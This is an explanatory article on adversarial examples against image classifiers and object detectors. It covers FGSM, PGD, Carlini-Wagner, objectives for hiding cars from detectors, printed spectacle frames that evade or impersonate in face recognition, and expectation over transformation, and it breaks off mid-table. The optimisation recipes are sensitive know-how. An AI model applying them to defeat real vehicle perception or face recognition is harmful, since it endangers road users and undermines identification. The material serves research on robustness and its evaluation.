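# Adversarial examples and physical evasion of object recognition

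## What recognition models do and what it means to fool one

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. The alteration may be a change to the stored pixels too faint for a person to notice, or a physical one, such as a sticker on a road sign, a printed shirt or an unusual paint job on a car. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) credits the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that a tiny perturbation could change the predictions of the best image models of the time. The survey covers the fields where physical attacks would matter most, including self-driving, face recognition, security surveillance and the analysis of drone and satellite images. How well an attack works depends partly on how one defines success, which in turn depends on what the model computes.

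### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one score for each label on a fixed list. It computes the scores through many layers of arithmetic. In the common convolutional design, each layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly each spot matches them. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts, and later ones to combinations such as wheels or fur. A training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the model on labelled photographs, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

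The last layer produces a raw score for each label. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Raw scores of 4 for "car", 2.5 for "truck" and 0 for "vase" become about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest score, so an attacker only needs to make another label score higher than "car". A plain classifier can't answer "nothing here" unless its makers included that label. Hiding an object in the full sense requires a model that can either report the object or leave it out.

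### Boxes, thresholds and duplicates

A detector outputs a list of any length, in which each entry has a box (a position, a height and a width), a label and a confidence score. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

The detector first generates far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the scene. One-stage detectors, such as most of the widely used YOLO family, compute boxes and labels in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain something and then refine and classify each region. The program then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which the user chooses. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) tried a range of thresholds on a separate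 set of images and kept the one that best balanced misses against false alarms. Other experimenters fix the threshold at 0.25 or 0.5.

The remaining boxes usually include several around the same object. Most detectors remove the duplicates with a procedure called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, discards any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes still left. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them shifted 20 pixels to the side, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the procedure discards the one with the lower score. DETR, a design built on the transformer architecture, does not need this step because it predicts its final set of boxes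 directly, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a detector that can run with or without non-maximum suppression.

### What an attacker may want

Let *x* be the image, *y* the right answer, *f* the model and *δ* the perturbation, or change to the pixel values. The altered image *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example if *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *y*. Researchers commonly also require the distance between *x* and *x* + *δ* to stay below a perturbation budget *ε*, for example by allowing no pixel to change by more than a few steps of brightness. The change must be deliberate, so a model that misreads a sign because of snow has made an ordinary error. The change need not be computed, however. If someone paints a car by eye to escape a detector and succeeds, photographs of that car are adversarial examples.

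The wrong answer can take several forms. An attacker can hide an object by pushing the confidence or objectness scores of all the candidate boxes around it below the threshold, so that the detector reports no box for it. Mislabelling leaves the box in place but raises the score of a wrong class above that of the right one; some attackers choose the wrong class in advance and others accept any. An attacker can also make the detector report an absent object by raising the scores of candidate boxes over empty road or sky. *TOG* (2020), which describes a family of attacks on stored images, shows all of these on a photograph of a person with a bicycle. After the hiding attack, the detector finds neither the person nor the bicycle. After the mislabelling attack, it keeps both boxes but labels them as a dog and a horse. The fabrication attack fills the image with false, high-confidence boxes.

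Most physical evasion aims to hide an object from the detector. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), posters and stickers stopped the detector YOLOv2 from reporting the target object at distances of up to 30 feet, indoors and outdoors. But on real objects, the same attack can cause both hiding and mislabelling. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues wrapped a Peugeot 307 in film printed with a computed pattern. The detectors found nothing in some of their photographs and reported a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase in others. Either error may keep a system that brakes only for cars from braking, but a system that brakes for any obstacle would still brake for a mislabelled car.

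### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and weights, and therefore exactly how each score responds to each pixel. Anyone who downloads a published detector has this kind of access to it. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit images and see the outputs. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a gray-box case, where the attacker knows, for example, the network's design but not its weights.

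A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is to query the model repeatedly and keep the changes that help. This can take many queries, each of which adds to the risk of discovery, though Wei and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that cut the number from thousands to dozens. The second is to compute the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in whose internals the attacker knows, and rely on transfer, which means that the attack also works on the real target. A surrogate is often the only option for attacking someone else's camera, because the camera's owner is unlikely to let strangers submit test images.

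Attacks also differ in whether the attacker can edit the image itself, regardless of their access to the model. Wei and colleagues call an attack digital if it changes pixels after the camera has formed the image, and physical if it changes the object or the path of the light before then, for instance with a transparent film over the lens. A digital attacker can change every pixel and tailor the perturbation to one image. Someone who paints an object controls only its surface, and the same pattern has to work from any distance and angle and in any light. The lens and the camera's processing distort the pattern further, and printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can. Cameras have difficulty capturing faint perturbations, so physical patterns tend to be bold, which makes them easier for people to notice. The usual limit on pixel changes means little for physical attacks, which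 are constrained instead by the area available, the colours that can be printed and how strange the object can look before someone inspects it.

### Counting the failures

Suppose someone photographs a car 100 times, repaints it, and takes another 100 photographs. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.25 misses the car in 4 photographs from the first set and 17 from the second. The miss rate, which is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, rises from 4% to 17%.

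Attack success rate is often a different measure, although it sounds like the same one. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports a test in which a car fitted with screens was filmed from four metres away in an underground car park, and counts every video frame in which the detector did not report a car as a car. By that rule the repainted car scores 17%, including any views that the detector would have missed in the old paint. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), which reports a test on a full-size Audi, counts only vehicles that the model detected in clean paint and no longer detects in camouflage. That rule reduces the base to 96. If the 4 original misses are among the 17, the rate is 13 out of 96, or 13.5%; if none of them are, it is 17 out of 96, or 17.7%. This second rule requires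 photographs from matching positions. Di and colleagues could not match theirs because about a week passed between the two sets while they had the film made and fitted, so they compared totals. Nguyen and colleagues mention an even stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds only if it suppresses every box in the image; a car detected as a vase would then count as a failed attack.

The threshold matters as much as the rule. Di and colleagues set it at 0.25, and the car-park experimenters set it at 0.5, so a car with a score of 0.4 counts as detected in the first study and as a successful attack in the second.

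Average precision (AP) is meant to avoid this dependence on one threshold by combining precision and recall over many thresholds. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, or one minus the miss rate. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) describe the calculation in *One Metric to Measure them All*. The evaluator matches boxes to real objects, usually requiring an IoU of at least 0.5, and allows each object one match. The evaluator then moves the confidence threshold through its whole range, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives AP as the sum AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the *n*-th threshold, so each gain in recall is weighted by the precision at that threshold.

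On the Peugeot, YOLOv5's miss rate rose from 3.87% to 17.00%, while its AP fell only from 98.80% to 94.06%. Di and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may come from how AP is calculated. The miss rate depends on one threshold, whereas AP also takes in all the lower ones. A car whose score has dropped from 0.6 to 0.15 is a miss at a threshold of 0.25, but its box is still further down the list and counts toward AP. The invented count below shows the size of the effect, assuming that every false alarm scores lower than every correct box.

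| | Original paint | After repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box, score 0.25 or higher | 96 | 83 |
| Correct box, score below 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| No correct box at any score | 1 | 5 |
| Miss rate at threshold 0.25 | 4% | 17% |
| AP | 99% | 95% |

Even if a dozen false alarms outrank all twelve of the weak boxes, AP is still roughly 94%. AP depends on the order of the scores. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), an earlier paper from Oksuz's group, points out that a detector could shrink all its scores into a narrow range and keep the same AP, as long as the order stayed the same. False alarms at the bottom of the list also do not lower AP. In an example from *Beyond mAP* (2022), a detector makes ten predictions for ten objects and gets one wrong. Its AP is 0.81 if the wrong prediction has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest, the same as without that prediction. Mislabelling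 can also go undetected, because AP is calculated separately for each class and a false "vase" does not affect the figure for cars.

For evasion, the miss rate at the working threshold is more informative than AP, because a camera or a car acts only on the boxes that pass the threshold. But the miss rate doesn't count false alarms, or drops in confidence that leave the score above the threshold. In one of Di and colleagues' photographs, the pattern cut the confidence from 0.90 to 0.74 and the detector still found the car. AP and the miss rate can also give conflicting results. With Faster R-CNN on the same Peugeot, AP fell from 97.40% to 92.00%, which suggests that the pattern worked, but the miss rate also fell, from 13.60% to 10.40%, which suggests the opposite.

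### Where opinions divide

Because of such results, some researchers regard physical evasion as a practical threat. Wei and colleagues, for example, consider physical attacks a growing danger to safety-critical systems. Others regard it as largely a laboratory effect. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued this early on. Its evidence came from printed signs photographed as if from a passing car, where the fine perturbations did not survive at a distance. Still others accept that a new coat can hide a vehicle but doubt that the computed pattern is responsible, because ordinary paint, meaning any covering whose pattern nobody computed against a model, may work as well. The disagreement is over four questions. How much of the effect remains on full-size objects outdoors? Does a pattern computed against one model work against others? Does a missed detection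 defeat the whole system, which may follow an object over many frames and have other sensors besides the camera? And can defences remove the weakness, even against an attacker who knows about them?

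## How a small change to the pixels changes the answer

Nobody in the dispute over physical evasion denies that a classifier can fail on a stored image that looks unchanged to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues set out to find the smallest change that would turn a correctly classified image into one with a label of their choice. They wrote the task as an optimisation problem, where *l* is the chosen label:

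minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *δ* between 0 and 1

Here ‖*δ*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so the group minimised *c*‖*δ*‖ plus the loss for label *l*, using a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. The constant *c* sets the penalty on large changes, and they searched for a value at which the label flipped and the change stayed small.

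The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The group's tests on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, indicate that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Computed changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero on the digits they had been trained on, but random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same networks. Even when the noise was so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, about half of the answers were still right.

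Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. When they altered digits to fool a network trained on the first half, a network trained on the second half misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of similar size. Enlarging the same alterations to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

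They had no firm explanation, but suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that a random search almost never finds but that are close to every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number on the number line. They also calculated the most by which each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers with trained weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. This is only an upper limit, so it allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist.

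### The gradient with respect to the image

The loss *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) depends on the weights *θ*, the image *x* and the correct label *y*. During training, the program holds the image fixed and computes how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker with white-box access can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. This gives the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓ*J*, which has one entry for every number in the image. If an entry is 3, raising that pixel value by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Backpropagation, the algorithm training already uses, computes all the entries in one pass from the last layer back to the first. This takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image.

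Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient. For a small change, the loss is approximately

*J*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *gₙδₙ*

where *gᵢ* is the gradient's entry for pixel value *i*. Suppose the perturbation budget allows each value to change by at most *ε*. Each product can then be made as large as possible separately, by raising the value by *ε* where *gᵢ* is positive and lowering it by *ε* where *gᵢ* is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

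*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

The method doesn't use the size of each entry. It changes a pixel that hardly affects the loss as much as one that affects it strongly, because the budget limits only the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel can change by the full amount.

Their best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and the classifier GoogLeNet. The budget was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. According to the 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples*, the label changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

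On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and remain easy to read. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Making the budget sixteen times as large made little difference, probably because a gradient computed at the original image poorly predicts how the network responds to images far from it.

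### Ten thousand small pushes

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method to argue that models have this weakness because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme non-linearity.

In a simple example, a linear classifier processes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "car" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the image scores 0.6. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.01 lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the score, so all 10,000 take off 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier no longer labels the image "car".

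If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The remaining shift is typically about 0.01 (0.0001 times the square root of 10,000), and the score almost always stays between 0.57 and 0.63. To match the attacker's shift of 1.0, the random changes would have to be a hundred times larger, which is the whole range from black to white at every pixel. In general, with *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the worst change shifts the score by *εmn*, while a random one shifts it by only about *εm*√*n*.

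This explains why networks that withstand heavy noise fail under a much weaker computed change, and why a single step along the gradient is often enough. It also predicts that simple models should be vulnerable, and they are. Logistic regression, a linear classifier of the kind just described, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further along the FGSM direction, the raw scores changed in almost straight lines and the wrong label held over a wide range of *ε*, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets.

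### Where the linear account falls short

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument accounts for growth in the attacker's shift as images get larger, but not for growth in the clean image's score, which stays at 0.6 in the example above. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the clean score also grows, and the ratio between the score and the shift stays the same. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each version. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels. Enlarging a digit adds hardly any new detail, so the test doesn't cover images that are more detailed as well as larger, but it does show that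 a high pixel count alone doesn't make a model easier to fool.

Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier trained on these ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Its answer changes only once an attacker has turned the right half grey, and by then a person would no longer call it black or white either. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and the linear account cannot predict which kinds of image will be vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that adversarial examples appear where the boundary between two labels runs very close to the region that real images occupy. Training can tilt the boundary towards the images along directions in which they hardly vary,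 with almost no effect on accuracy on unaltered images.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they behave exactly like a linear model within a small region of possible images and switch to a different linear model in the next region. On small networks, they computed every switch along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. They found many, whereas a fully linear network would have none, and there were usually more than along a random direction of the same length. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the approximation behind FGSM was poor.

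Other evidence supports the linear account. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tracked the raw score of the wrong label along a straight line from each of 1,000 test images in two collections to an adversarial version. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a score can rise steadily overall while its slope varies greatly from one step to the next, and the two groups also computed their adversarial examples differently. The linear account is best taken as an explanation of how small changes to many pixels add up. It does not predict how large a change a given network will need, and it does not rule out other causes, such as a reliance on faint features that different models share and people overlook.

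### Many small steps within a budget

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker should compute it again after each short step. That is the idea of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. They state the attacker's problem as finding, among all the perturbations that the budget allows, the one with the highest loss:

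maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

PGD approaches the maximum as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step *α* in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Put back any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original, or out of the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
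5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the projection, the update is

*xᵗ*⁺¹ = Π(*xᵗ* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *xᵗ*, *y*)))

With a budget of 8 brightness levels and *α* = 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 might start the search at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back down, a correction that FGSM cannot make.

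The gain from extra steps is easiest to see on a network that resists the simpler attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. With pixel changes limited to 8 brightness levels, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

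PGD can miss the worst perturbation even with more steps, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, the group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at different points but reached nearly the same loss. The group therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

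### The smallest change that works

PGD takes the size of the change as given and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner went back to the question that Szegedy's group had asked, which fixes the wrong label in advance and looks for the smallest change that produces it. For a target label *t*, their main attack solves

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)

*f*(*x*′) = max( max{*Z*(*x*′)ᵢ : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ , −*κ* )

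In this formula *f* is a penalty, not the classifier, and *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ is the raw score of label *i* before softmax. Suppose an image has raw scores of 4 for "car", 2.5 for "truck" and 0 for "vase", and the target is "vase". The penalty starts at 4, the amount by which the highest other score exceeds that of "vase", and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With *κ* = 0 it then stops falling, and the optimiser can reduce the size of the change. With *κ* = 5 the penalty keeps falling until "vase" leads by 5, which requires a larger change but gives a more confident wrong answer.

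Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties and found that the choice affected the size of the change by up to a factor of three. Penalties based on the output of softmax can do badly, because softmax flattens differences when one label is far ahead. For one such penalty, the average gradient was about 500,000 times smaller at the clean image than at the nearest adversarial example. A value of *c* large enough to start the search was then far too large for its later steps. Penalties based on raw scores largely avoid this problem. The attack tries different values of *c* to find the smallest that still produces the target label. It also keeps every pixel valid by writing *x* + *δ* as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising over *w*.

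They also built versions for two other measures of size, the number of changed pixels and the largest change to any one pixel. The table gives the largest change, averaged over successful attempts, for ImageNet photographs and the classifier Inception v3. It is measured in steps of brightness out of 255, and the success rate is in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong label | A randomly chosen label | The hardest of 100 labels |
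|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.0 (100%) | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 1.0 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |

The slower methods don't help an attacker here who will accept any error, but they do help one who needs a particular label. They are also useful for judging defences. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on every image. The defence had made the raw scores so large that softmax returned almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient rounded to zero. Adversarial examples still existed, but the earlier attacks needed a usable gradient to find them.

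### From one label to many boxes

All these methods also work on a detector, because backpropagation can trace how its scores depend on the pixels, but the attacker has to optimise a different quantity. With a classifier, the attacker needs one wrong score to overtake the right one. A detector that proposes three boxes in every cell of three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, scores 25,200 candidate boxes, and dozens of them may lie on the same car.

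To hide the car, the attacker has to push all of those below the confidence threshold. Suppose that three overlapping boxes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and that the threshold is 0.25. Non-maximum suppression normally discards the second and third as duplicates. If the attacker lowers only the first, to 0.2, the second box takes its place in the output and the car is still detected. A suitable objective therefore uses the scores before the duplicates are removed. With *sᵢ* for the score of candidate box *i* and *τ* for the threshold, one possibility is

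minimise Σ max(*sᵢ* − *τ*, 0), summed over all candidate boxes on the object

A box contributes nothing to the loss once its score is below the threshold, so the optimiser lowers only the scores still above it. Minimising the highest score alone is simpler, but each step acts on only one box, and a neighbouring box may then have the highest score.

For mislabelling or fabrication, the attacker sums different scores and raises them instead of lowering them. The attacker can also maximise the detector's whole training loss, as PGD does with a classifier. But that loss also grows when boxes shift or false alarms appear, so a high loss does not mean that the detector has missed the object.

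### Why invisible changes rarely help on a real object

Someone who prints a faint perturbation and sticks it on a car can't control how the printed dots line up with the camera's pixels. In the linear example, the attack works because each change has the right sign for its pixel. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated and the pattern lands one pixel to the left, only about half the signs still match, and the score shifts by about 0.01 instead of 1.0, no more than it would with random noise. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a simple shift of the whole scene matters less, but a different distance or angle still changes the pattern. At twice the distance, each camera pixel averages four printed dots, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Tanay and Griffin note that the perturbation in the GoogLeNet example consists mostly of such fine detail.

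Camera noise matters less because its random changes nearly cancel in the score, just as they do without an attack. The loss of fine detail is more serious, though it is not always total. Carlini and Wagner mention an earlier experiment in which adversarial images still worked after someone photographed them.

The other limit is the area an attacker can change. Suppose the car fills 5% of the image in the linear example, or 500 pixels. Changing only those pixels by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.05, which leaves it at 0.55. To shift the score by 1.0 again, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.2, a fifth of the range from black to white, which anyone standing near the car would see. Area is usually less of a limit with a detector, because the scores of the boxes on the car depend mostly on the car's own pixels. Even so, an attacker who can alter only the object has little reason to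 keep each change faint, and can use the same gradients to compute a bold pattern for whatever part of the surface is available.

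## The case that printed patterns are a practical threat

Physical attacks require bold patterns, but those who consider them a practical threat don't see this as much of an obstacle. A few strips of tape on a stop sign look like vandalism, which most people ignore. Comiter (2019) made this case to policymakers in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He imagines a terrorist who walks from junction to junction with a $1.50 roll of electrical tape and makes self-driving cars mistake stop signs for green lights.

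Comiter argues that these attacks differ from ordinary hacking, which usually exploits a mistake in the code that a programmer can correct. A model trained on thousands of photographs of stop signs learns the colours and shapes that go with the label, and its answer can become arbitrary when someone adds a pattern that those photographs never contained. He compares this to the inflatable tanks the Allies set up before D-Day. German analysts searched aerial photographs for the shapes and markings of tanks, so painted balloons fooled them. In his view, the weakness comes from the way models learn, so no software patch removes it, and an attacker can alter the object without breaking into a computer. He wants regulators to require government and high-risk private users to assess the danger before deploying a system and to prepare a response. He also notes that people under autocratic governments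 could use the same attacks to protect themselves from surveillance.

In the experiment Comiter cites to support his claim about tape, the classifier labelled the stop sign as a speed limit sign, not a green light. Most of the evidence for his side comes from that experiment and five other demonstrations between 2016 and 2019.

### Through the printer and the camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether a faint perturbation survives being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs with FGSM and two methods that take many small steps, printed the clean and altered versions on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone. A program cut out each image, straightened it and passed it to Inception v3, the classifier they had used to compute the attack. They did nothing to help the perturbations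 survive. The table shows the results for 102 randomly chosen images per method, with a budget of 16 brightness steps. The last column gives their "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after printing and photographing.

| Method | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
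| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Small steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The crudest method, FGSM, survived printing and photographing best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the other two methods find subtler changes, which depend on exact pixel values and are easily lost. In separate tests on stored images, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the changes made in small steps, while adjusting brightness and contrast had little effect. They conclude that an attacker using FGSM could expect about two-thirds of the printed images to be mislabelled. Even without an attack, the classifier mislabelled about a fifth of the images once they had been photographed.

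The attackers took all the photographs in normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They also knew the model's weights, although a separate phone app also gave wrong labels when they showed it a few printouts. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with 113 printouts and a method that computes the loss from the model's predictions after printing and photographing. With budgets of 2 to 16 steps, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Faint changes can therefore still work when photographed if the attacker fits them to the printing and photographing process, though this test also used flat pictures on paper.

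Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, put the pattern on something a person could wear. They first attacked face recognition on stored images by changing the whole face, which always worked and took an average change of only 1.7 brightness steps per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern shifted each pixel by an average of 22.9 steps, far more than the attack itself. They therefore limited the changes to a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed bold colours there. To find the pattern *r* that makes the wearer look like a chosen person *k*, they solved

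minimise Σ loss(*x* + *r*, *k*) + *κ*₁ · TV(*r*) + *κ*₂ · NPS(*r*), summed over a set of photographs *x* of the wearer

where *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ set the weight of two penalties. Using many photographs favours a pattern that works in slightly different poses. The program also moved and tilted the frames a little at every step, because real glasses slip.

TV stands for total variation and is the smoothness penalty. For a pattern with pixel values *rᵢⱼ*,

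TV(*r*) = Σ √( (*rᵢ,ⱼ* − *rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ*)² + (*rᵢ,ⱼ* − *rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁*)² )

A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while a row that rises evenly from 0 to 1 in four steps has a total variation of 1. Penalising total variation makes the optimiser favour broad patches of colour, which a camera records more reliably than sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels.

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it to see which colours came out, and reduced the result to a set *P* of 30. The score of a pixel with colour *q* is the product of its distances to all of them:

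NPS(*q*) = ∏ |*q* − *p*|, for all *p* in *P*

The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, and each pixel's score is the product of its distances from the printable colours. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0 × 0.3 = 0, and a white pixel (1.0) scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the optimiser can lower the score by darkening the white pixel. Some later attacks instead use the distance to the nearest printable colour, which would be 0.2 for the white pixel.

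The printed frames cost about $0.22 a pair. Three of the researchers wore them in front of two networks they had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When the aim was only to avoid recognition, the frames worked in at least 97% of the photographs in five of six tests. In the sixth they never worked, and the wearer needed larger frames to reach 80%. Impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of the photographs in four tests and in about 16% in the other two. In one test the network labelled a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, but in only 48% when labels below a minimum confidence were rejected.

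Everyone stood at a fixed distance, with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows. The wearers' comparison photographs showed them without the frames, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the pattern from that of wearing glasses. This matters for the smaller network because only one person in its training set wore glasses, the man whose normal-sized frames failed. The researchers suspected that the network had come to associate glasses with him. One of the successful impersonations was of him, so plain glasses might have contributed to that result. A plain pair of the same shape would have been a size-matched control, an object as large as the attack pattern but without its computed colours.

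The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that the group later called these frames conspicuous. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the group reported frames that were less conspicuous and more robust. Live face recognition remains a harder test than stored images. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tried out designers' disguises in real life and found that digital perturbation attacks work well but miss much of the complexity of real life.

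### One pattern for many views

A road sign or a parked car has to fool the camera from more than one position. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general method for this, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range *T* of simulated viewing conditions and optimises the average result over all of them. If *t*(*x*) is the object *x* as the camera would see it under condition *t*, and *k* is the wrong label that the attacker wants, the task is

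maximise the average over *t* in *T* of [ log *P*(*k* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

*P* is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. The second term, weighted by *λ*, penalises visible differences *d* between the altered object *x*′ and the original. The invented figures below omit that term and compare two patterns under three conditions.

| Viewing condition | Pattern A: probability of the wrong label | Log | Pattern B: probability of the wrong label | Log |
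|---|---|---|---|---|
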